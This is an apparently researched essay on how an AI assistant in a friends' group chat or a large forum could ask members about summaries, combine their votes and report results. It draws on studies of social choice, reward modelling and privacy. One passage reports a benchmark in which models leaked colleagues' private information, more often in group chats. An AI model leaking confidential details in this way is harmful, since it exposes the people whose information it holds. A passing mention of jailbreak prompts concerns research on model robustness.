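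This is good evidence that developers can turn a public consultation into training material without making the model less capable. The participants were again strangers, who answered as members of the American public rather than of a group they had chosen to join. On average, each person voted on only about 3 per cent of the statements, so the method also assumes that people who didn't see a statement are similar to those who did.

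### Trials with classmates and friends

*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied people writing rules for a group they belonged to. Sixty-eight students in two university classes helped write their own course policies on generative AI. In each class, the researchers randomly assigned students to the full PolicyCraft system or to a simpler version that only let them write, edit and discuss policies.

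The full system also asked students to vote on whether particular uses of AI should be allowed, whatever the current policy said. When most students would allow something the policy prohibited, the system suggested editing the policy. This helped students tell disagreements about wording from disagreements about what people should be able to do.

| | Class 1, simpler version | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 2, simpler version | Class 2, PolicyCraft |
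|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Policies proposed | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Policies with strong support | 7 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| Share with strong support | 23% | 74% | 37% | 73% |

A policy counted as having strong support if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the number of students. In the first class, students using PolicyCraft produced twice as many such policies as students using the simpler version. In the second, they produced only one more, and the large difference in percentages was mostly because the other group proposed more policies that didn't reach that threshold. Students using PolicyCraft also found it easier to understand why others disagreed.

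The researchers assigned students at random, but each version had only one group per class, so a few persuasive students could have affected a whole group's result. Two of the researchers also taught the classes. The trial is therefore promising evidence for asking about cases, but it does not show how large the benefit is.

*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to bots on Discord, a chat platform made up of separate communities called servers. Members described in ordinary language when a bot should act and what it should do. The software then generated difficult test cases, such as ones that exposed an ambiguous instruction, and members voted on the bot's responses. By default, a change needed three upvotes to take effect.

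Thirty-one people from six servers used Botender for five days. One server belonged to a close-knit group of five friends, all of whom took part. When they saw the replies of a proposed "gaslighting" bot, they became reluctant to approve it because it dismissed people's feelings. The bot's description had evidently not made this obvious. Participants rated their agreement that their bot reflected their community at 6.10 out of 7, and 30 of the 31 wanted to keep using the system.

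The field trial had no comparison group. The researchers paid participants $100 each and required them to create or edit a proposal every day, so their activity is weak evidence of how much work members would do unprompted. Three upvotes represented 60 per cent of the five friends on one server but 0.7 per cent of the 429 members on a student organisation's server, where only six members took part.

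Members of one small group said they had little disagreement because they all thought alike. They may well have been right, but the group would have given the same impression if friends were keeping their objections to themselves. Botender made members' votes part of an open process and did not test whether letting members object privately would have changed the result.

### Consent in a group chat

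Borges and Gill (2026) argue in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* that consent to an AI agent's presence in a chat is separate from consent to its processing of messages. They studied Liv, an agent that Borges had built and added to nine group chats with his friends. One friend was hurt when Liv did not react to a photograph of her baby. She had agreed to Liv's presence, but nobody had explained that Liv could store what people shared in a memory that Borges owned.

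Their evidence is a personal account and 12 interviews with people who knew Borges. Borges also sells a product based on Liv. This evidence is enough to show that one kind of consent can be present without the other, but not how often that happens. When Borges later asked 13 people for permission to use their messages in the research, all agreed. They may have been happy to, but it is harder to refuse a friend than a stranger.

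Members also could not tell whether Liv was speaking on Borges's instructions or on its own initiative. If one of the seven friends owned the assistant and it asked whether anyone minded summaries, the others might reasonably think he was behind the question. An assistant should say who asked it to raise the matter.

OpenAI reduced some of these risks by limiting what the assistant knew. According to its announcement, *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), people had to accept an invitation to join a chat, and ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory there or create new memories from the conversation. Users could also give it custom instructions for each chat, but the announcement describes no vote on them, so accepting an invitation did not necessarily mean agreeing with how the assistant would behave.

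### Keeping private answers private

An assistant that questions members privately and then speaks to the whole group must keep their answers confidential. Yang and colleagues list this among the basic problems of serving several users, since the assistant may know more than any one of them. If it asks each of the seven friends a private question, it must keep each answer from the other six, which makes 42 possible disclosures to avoid. A single message to the group chat can reveal an answer to everyone.

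*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models keep such secrets in 562 simulated workplace chats. The model spoke for one worker and had notes that mixed useful facts with sensitive ones, such as a health condition. A colleague then asked a legitimate question, and a careless answer could reveal the sensitive facts. When comparing group and private conversations, the researchers also told the model who should not receive the information.

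GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 26.7 per cent of group conversations and 14.2 per cent of private ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 23.5 and 9.9 per cent. Six of the seven models leaked more in groups. The chats were synthetic and the questions deliberately risky, so the rates in ordinary use could be much lower. Still, the measured rates are high enough that an assistant should not rely on an instruction to be discreet. It would be safer to store the friends' private answers separately and give the model that writes to the chat only what it needs, although the experiment did not test this design.

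Sending answers to a company's servers also creates a privacy risk. *GroupGPT* (2026) warns that group chat logs in general may contain personal information about everyone in the chat.

### When to speak

Even a good question can be unwelcome in the middle of another conversation. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted 89 people by shared interest into chat groups of two to four. After chatting, participants privately wrote messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed and marked when each should have appeared. They then saw one another's answers.

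The participants who judged a message all chose the same ideal moment for only 30 per cent of messages, but for 77 per cent there was a moment they would all have accepted. When they reconsidered after seeing the others' answers, they kept their original choice 85 per cent of the time. They might yield more often on a question that could cause offence than on one about timing.

Given the complete transcript, models matched at least one participant's ideal moment in 57.8 per cent of cases. When they had to decide as the conversation unfolded, they did so in only 19.0 per cent, and 46.4 per cent of their messages came before anyone wanted them. People who had not taken part in the chats did only slightly better at deciding live, matching an ideal moment in 23.7 per cent of cases and sending 39.7 per cent of their messages too early. The models' reasoning usually treated relevance as sufficient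 reason to send a message and hardly ever included the option of waiting.

Training can also make an assistant too quiet. In *When2Speak* (2026), four models trained to decide when to speak and what to say rarely interrupted at the wrong time, but missed between 74 and 79 per cent of the turns at which they should have spoken. Groups may disagree about how readily an assistant should speak, so the system should ask them about this too.

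### A procedure for the astronomy forum

The following procedure is an inference from this evidence and the research on norms, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The assistant should first ask the moderators for permission to run a survey and for any rules that already apply, then write privately to a random sample of accounts that have logged in recently, whether or not they post. It should record how often each respondent posts and how long ago they joined, because the answers may need to be weighted or reported separately.

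Members should answer before a public thread opens, since early votes and comments can influence later ones. Even anonymous answers can reflect the group's influence, as in the experiment with photographs, so the survey should ask about the member's own wishes first and avoid opening with a reminder of what amateur astronomers stand for. The questions could be:

1. When you read a thread, would you personally like an AI summary always, only when you ask for one, or never?
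2. When other people read a thread that contains your posts, which of these would you prefer?
3. Out of 100 members, how many do you think would choose each answer to the first question?
4. Would most members disapprove if the assistant posted a summary that nobody had asked for?
5. A newcomer asks for a summary of a 300-post argument about telescope mounts, and the summary leaves out a minority view. Should the assistant have posted it?

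The first two questions separate a member's interests as a reader from those as a writer, since the Wikipedia dispute suggests the two can differ. The third and fourth measure beliefs about other members. If respondents guess on average that 70 per cent of members want automatic summaries, but only 30 per cent of respondents do, they have overestimated support, and the forum should know this before it debates the issue. The fifth borrows PolicyCraft's use of concrete cases.

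A public discussion can follow. The assistant should then ask the same people the first two questions again. Any change in their answers would show how the discussion affected them, but not whether arguments or pressure caused the change.

### A procedure for the seven friends

A survey like this would seem out of place among friends. Administrators of family and friendship groups told Nayak and colleagues that written rules would feel too formal, and one expected his friends to mock him for posting any. They preferred to handle problems quietly, often by private message. The assistant's questions should also be brief and informal.

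It should begin with a private message to each friend, before it has summarised anything:

- "Someone suggested that I could summarise this chat. I'd have to read and process everyone's messages to do it. Is there anything about that you'd rather avoid?"

The friend can then object without starting a quarrel. The assistant should explain that it won't pass on names, but it cannot promise complete secrecy. In a group of seven, anyone who hears an objection they didn't make knows it came from one of six people, and the wording may give that person away. If someone worries that a summary will repeat news of a break-up, the assistant can mention this alongside a few concerns it would have raised anyway.

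The open conversation should take place whether or not anyone objected, so that its happening reveals nothing. Here the friends should speak under their own names. In the photograph experiment, members of bond-based groups moved closer to the norm when they could see each other, so the conversation may well change what they say. But a joint decision depends on what people openly express, and private answers cannot produce one. The assistant could ask:

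- "Would you like me to summarise the chat automatically, only when one of you asks, or not at all?"
- "If one of you is away and asks what they missed, may I include personal news?"
- "Can any one of you tell me to stop later, or would you all have to agree?"

The last question matters because one member normally can't cancel a joint commitment alone. If all seven agree that any one of them may stop the summaries, the assistant can honor one member's later request to stop without breaking the agreement.

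Before starting, the assistant should ask each friend privately whether they are content with the result. If one says no, it should hold off and tell the chat that the question is still open. If six agree and the seventh has not replied, it should wait for the seventh.

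## How should the answers be combined and reported?

The result depends on how the assistant combines the members' answers, because reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same seven rankings. Developers may apply such a rule without deliberately choosing it, since training a model on pooled comparisons can amount to counting votes. Friends and forum members probably need different rules, but the argument for this is mostly inference.

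### Seven rankings and two winners

Suppose four of the seven friends rank X (always summarise) first, Y (only on request) second and Z (never) third. The other three rank Y first, Z second and X third.

X wins under majority rule, as the first choice of four friends. It would also beat either of the other options by four votes to three in a head-to-head vote. Y wins under the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, X gets 8 points, Y gets 10 and Z gets 3.

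Y wins partly because nobody ranks it last and partly because the list includes Z, which all seven like less than Y. If the assistant had offered only X and Y, X would have won by 4 points to 3. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence which one wins, and in the chat the assistant writes it.

The Borda count can also reward lying. If three of the four friends who want X falsely rank Y last, Y falls to 7 points, Z rises to 6, and X wins with 8. In a majority vote between two options, nobody has a reason to misreport their preference.

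Now suppose that one of the three, Nadia, will stop confiding in the chat if the friends choose X. Neither rule reflects this, because she ranks the options the same way as two friends who would only find the summaries annoying. The assistant could instead ask for ratings out of 10 and add them up, as in Yang and colleagues' formula. Suppose the four rate X 10 and Y 8, the two rate X 6 and Y 10, and Nadia rates X 0 and Y 10. Y then wins by 62 to 52. But if the four rate Y 5 instead of 8, X wins by 52 to 50, and nobody can check whether their ratings are sincere.

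The four might also change their minds if they knew about Nadia, because she would stop confiding in them. The assistant should therefore raise the concern before anyone votes, without naming her.

### The same proportions in a forum

If the astronomy forum's members split in the same proportions, about 22,900 would rank the options as the four friends do and about 17,100 as the other three do. X would still win under majority rule, and Y would still win under the Borda count. One member in seven, or about 5,700 people, would confide less under X.

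The two kinds of group differ in which other rules would work. Suppose any member could veto a change. If each member of a group of 40,000 independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be about 2 per cent. If each of seven friends independently had a 1 in 20 chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be about 70 per cent.

The forum could instead let members choose for themselves, though this would work less well in the chat. Each reader could decide whether to see summaries, and each writer could keep her posts out of them. A summary of a 300-post thread can leave out a few posts and still be useful. But a summary of the friends' evening without Nadia's messages might make little sense, and the others' replies could still reveal what she had written.

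### When training a model amounts to holding an election

Developers often train a reward model on comparisons from many people without recording who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this can produce the same ranking as a Borda count. The standard method assumes that each option *a* has a single score *u*(*a*), and that the chance of someone preferring *a* to *b* is

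*e*<sup>*u*(*a*)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*u*(*a*)</sup> + *e*<sup>*u*(*b*)</sup>).

Training finds the scores that best fit the comparisons. If people want different things, one set of scores may not fit all their comparisons. In that case, the method ranks options by the average chance that people prefer each one to the alternatives, which is equivalent to its Borda count.

Among the friends, X wins four-sevenths of its comparisons with Y and four-sevenths of those with Z, for an average of 0.57. Y wins three-sevenths of its comparisons with X and all of those with Z, for an average of 0.71. Z averages 0.21. These averages are the earlier point totals divided by 14. With X's score set at 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.43 for Y and −1.10 for Z. These scores imply that 61 per cent of the friends prefer Y to X, but only 43 per cent do.

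The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a model that can give any option any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores so that a single best fit always exists. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, and the choice of pairs can change the winner. If the friends compared X with Y more than three times as often as they compared either one with Z, X would get the highest score. A developer could therefore reverse the result, perhaps without noticing, even if everyone's opinions stayed the same.

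Pooling can also hide how much a decision harms a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-application chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college. The same would happen to Nadia, because each comparison counts once, however much it matters to the person making it.

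The fitted scores rank options by their average benefit if differences between people affect every option in the same way, apart from chance. Nadia's loss doesn't meet this condition because it arises only under X. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that deterministically learns scores from such comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average benefit. They warn that catering to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they don't conclude that the strongest preferences should always win.

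Their alternative is to have the model estimate a range of scores for each option. They tested it on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the replies accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores with the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent with the harmlessness data alone and 53 per cent with both. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the method could detect a conflict that nobody had labelled.

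In another version, they judged each reply by a score near the bottom of that reply's range. The model then scored the harmful reply higher for 13.4 per cent of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving, compared with 25.1 per cent for a standard model. Its accuracy at recognising helpful replies fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

The test combined two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, so it is indirect evidence about communities. Judging options by their worst scores would work somewhat like a veto. In the chat, it would probably rule out X because of Nadia. In the forum, the bottom 1 per cent would be 400 members, and their dislike could outweigh everyone else's wishes.

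Vincent Conitzer and colleagues later argued that developers should choose the rule deliberately, in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Luise Ge and colleagues studied reward models that score options by a weighted sum of their features. They showed that standard training can make such a model rank an option above one that everybody prefers to it. For the friends, this would mean ranking Z above Y.

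Other proposals differ in their goals. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang, 2025) compared how far different methods can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction. Standard methods, including DPO, had worse guarantees than one that looks for a policy no rival would beat in a head-to-head vote. In the chat, that method would pick X. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) instead aims to make the least satisfied subgroup as satisfied as possible, which would pick Y if the ratings out of 10 were sincere. Both methods have a clear rationale, so mathematics alone can't settle whether to favor the four friends or the three.

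### Consent among friends, majority rule in forums

There is a good case for requiring everyone's consent in the chat. The burden of X falls on one person, whom the others know and will keep seeing. She cannot easily leave without losing her friends. The same four people may also outvote the same three repeatedly. If the seven split this way on ten questions, majority rule would never give the three their first choice, although they make up 43 per cent of the group.

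A veto would produce a sensible result here. The chat starts without summaries (option Z), and Nadia would block a change to X. All seven prefer Y to Z, so nobody has a good reason to block Y. One of the four could threaten to block Y unless he got X, but carrying out the threat would leave him with Z, his last choice.

In the forum, people who lose one vote may win the next, and leaving is usually easier for them. Many of the people affected by a decision have not joined yet. These are reasons to use majority rule or a stated principle, such as "No software may summarise a member's posts without her permission". Newcomers can read a principle before they join, whereas a series of polls might produce contradictory rules.

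A veto favours whatever is already happening. If an app had turned summaries on before asking, any of the other friends could keep them on by vetoing a change, even if Nadia objected. The starting point should therefore be the option that intrudes least on the members, which here is Z.

Sonja Utz and Kai Sassenberg (2002) studied fairness in the two kinds of group. Their work is usually summarized as finding that members of bond-based groups pay more attention to what they personally gain and contribute, while members of identity-based groups pay more attention to the whole group's gains. This partly supports the proposal. A friend who loses by a decision may not feel that the others' gains make up for it, while a committed forum member might accept a loss for the forum's sake. But the research was about distributing rewards, not voting. It also suggests a risk that people focused on their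 own returns could use a veto selfishly.

Theorists disagree about whether fairness should depend on the group. According to *The dimension of social solidarity in distributive justice*, some theories treat principles of justice as universally valid, while others see them as local or socially constructed. The paper argues that social context is part of what distributive justice means, and it combines features such as a group's goals and emotional climate into a single dimension of solidarity. This argument is conceptual, and people who apply different standards to friends and strangers could still be wrong to do so.

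Someone might object that every member of any group deserves an equal say. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that with two options, only majority rule treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single change of vote break a tie. A veto treats voters alike, since anyone can use it, but it favors Z, because one person can keep Z while replacing it takes all seven. The other six could fairly complain that Nadia has more influence over the result than all of them together.

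The best reply is to limit the veto to matters on which a member has a special claim. Nadia could refuse to let the assistant process her messages, but could not stop it from summarising the others' messages, and each of them could refuse on the same terms. The same rule gives a veto to a forum member who has written about her health, but gives no friend a veto over which bar the group visits. The kind of group is therefore only a rough guide to the right rule, and matters less than who bears the burden and whether they can leave.

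### What developers tell their models about several users

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should behave, and both rank people by role. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, who build products with Claude, and then to users. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the version of 29 October 2026.

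A ranking of roles does not settle a dispute between people with the same role, such as the seven friends if they were all users. The Model Spec of February 2025 let a later instruction replace an earlier one at the same level. That is reasonable when one person changes her mind, but in a group chat it would favour whoever wrote last.

A model might not even treat all seven as users. The constitution distinguishes users from other people in a conversation, such as the other party to a negotiation. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate towards these other people without representing their interests. If one friend had added the assistant and asked it for a summary, a model could treat the other six as non-users. Their wishes would then count for less than under any of the voting rules.

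A developer could prevent this by writing a rule into the assistant's instructions, since *Claude's Constitution* lets operators adjust Claude's defaults and decide what users may change. But the members would still be following the developer's rule unless they could choose their own. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of the constitution, also want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life. A veto limited to a member's own messages fits this, although they don't draw that conclusion.

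The updated Model Spec is more directly useful on privacy. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Spec's requirement of "contextual integrity", which means that information suitable for a private reply may not be suitable for a message to others. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) explains the Spec's example of a user who has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant. When she later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants, the message must not reveal the pregnancy. Nadia's objection needs the same protection. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

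Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's warning to models not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. The warning is about individual users, but the same mistake is possible with groups.

### Describing a group without counting its members

An assistant could describe what it expects a typical member to say instead of counting answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested how well models do this for demographic groups. They told four models to answer as people with 16 identities, such as White men, members of Generation Z and people with impaired vision. They also recruited 3,200 people in the United States, some to answer as themselves and others to imitate a group they did not belong to. For each group and question, they collected 100 free-text answers from each model,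 100 from members of the group and 100 from imitators.

Wang and colleagues used six measures to test whether the models' answers were closer to insiders' answers or to outsiders' imitations of them. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for each identity on what life in America is like for people who hold it, and 48 on political questions.

| Identity | Life in America: closer to outsiders | Politics: closer to outsiders |
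|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary people | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On politics, the models were also closer to outsiders in 27 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 for women. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote as a person with impaired vision and focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. The pattern did not appear in more constrained tasks, such as explaining whether a message was offensive. The six measures draw on the same answers, so 24 comparisons are much weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments.

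The evidence that models understate the variety within groups is more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted responses into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. In the astronomy forum, a model that always gave the more likely answer would produce 100 simulated members who all preferred X, although 43 per cent of real members prefer Y.

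Wang and colleagues attribute both errors to training. Online text seldom records its author's identity, so a passage that mentions a group may well come from an outsider. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely text. To correct the errors, they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre," which often brought the answers closer to those of insiders. They also made GPT-4's output more random, but it became nonsense before it was as varied as people's answers.

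Those models date from 2023, but later research supports the concern. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's simulated survey answers varied less than real ones. Marlene Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested five newer models and found that they still struggled to portray marginalised groups, though names and interview-style prompts reduced stereotyping. Also, people who share a demographic label do not necessarily form a group with its own norms.

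Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) did better by giving a model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each of 1,052 Americans. The simulated people matched the real people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later. The simulations were also less biased across racial and political groups than those based on demographic descriptions. This is good evidence that models can simulate people without flattening the differences between them. But an assistant could ask a friend what she thinks of summaries in one minute, rather than interview her for two hours to simulate her answer.

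### One voice, a distribution or named positions

Having counted the answers, the assistant could report them in at least three ways.

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One voice | "The chat prefers Y." | It hides that four friends would rather have X |
| Distribution | "Four of you put X first and three put Y first." | It says nothing about how much anyone cares, and friends may guess who is who |
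| Named positions | "Nadia and two others want Y, and the rest want X." | It exposes people who answered in confidence |

A single answer suits a joint decision, but it is misleading as a summary of private preferences, which are usually best reported as a distribution. In the forum, the assistant could report that 57 per cent of 400 randomly chosen members put X first, with a margin of error of about five points, and that everyone in the sample preferred Y to Z. It should also disclose that majority rule and the Borda count favour different options, because readers who see only one winner will think the result was clearer than it was.

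A distribution for 40,000 members reveals almost nothing about any one member unless the assistant breaks it down into very small subgroups. A figure for "moderators who joined this year" might describe two people. Statistical agencies often withhold such small counts, and an assistant could do the same.

In a group of seven, reporting only the totals can still reveal how individuals answered. If the result is seven to none, everyone learns how everyone else answered. If it is six to one, the lone dissenter learns this too. If four want X and three want Y, members may guess who is on each side from past conversations. A running total reveals more, since anyone who knows who has just replied can see which number went up.

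Random noise would protect the forum's members but not help the chat much. In a variant of a method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, each person tosses a coin in private. On heads she answers truthfully, and on tails she lets a second toss choose between X and Y. Nobody can be sure that any single answer is truthful, but the assistant can still estimate the overall split. If all 40,000 members took part, the typical error would be about 0.4 percentage points. For the seven friends in the chat, it would be about 33 points, or more than two people.

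The friends could instead see only the outcome. Suppose the assistant has asked each of them privately which options they could accept, and all seven have accepted Y. It could then write, "Everyone is fine with summaries on request, so shall we start with that?" This is true and does not reveal who rejected X. Askell and Carlsmith's standard of honesty would allow it, since they rule out even white lies but let Claude keep some things to itself. "Everyone likes Y best" would break that standard, because the friends said only that they could accept Y.

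Reporting only the outcome also has a drawback, because the four friends who want X would not learn that they are a majority and might feel cheated if they found out later. The assistant should therefore ask the friends, before anyone answers, whether they want to see the counts or only the outcome. If any of them prefers not to show the counts, it should report only the outcome, since it cannot take back a count once the others have seen it.
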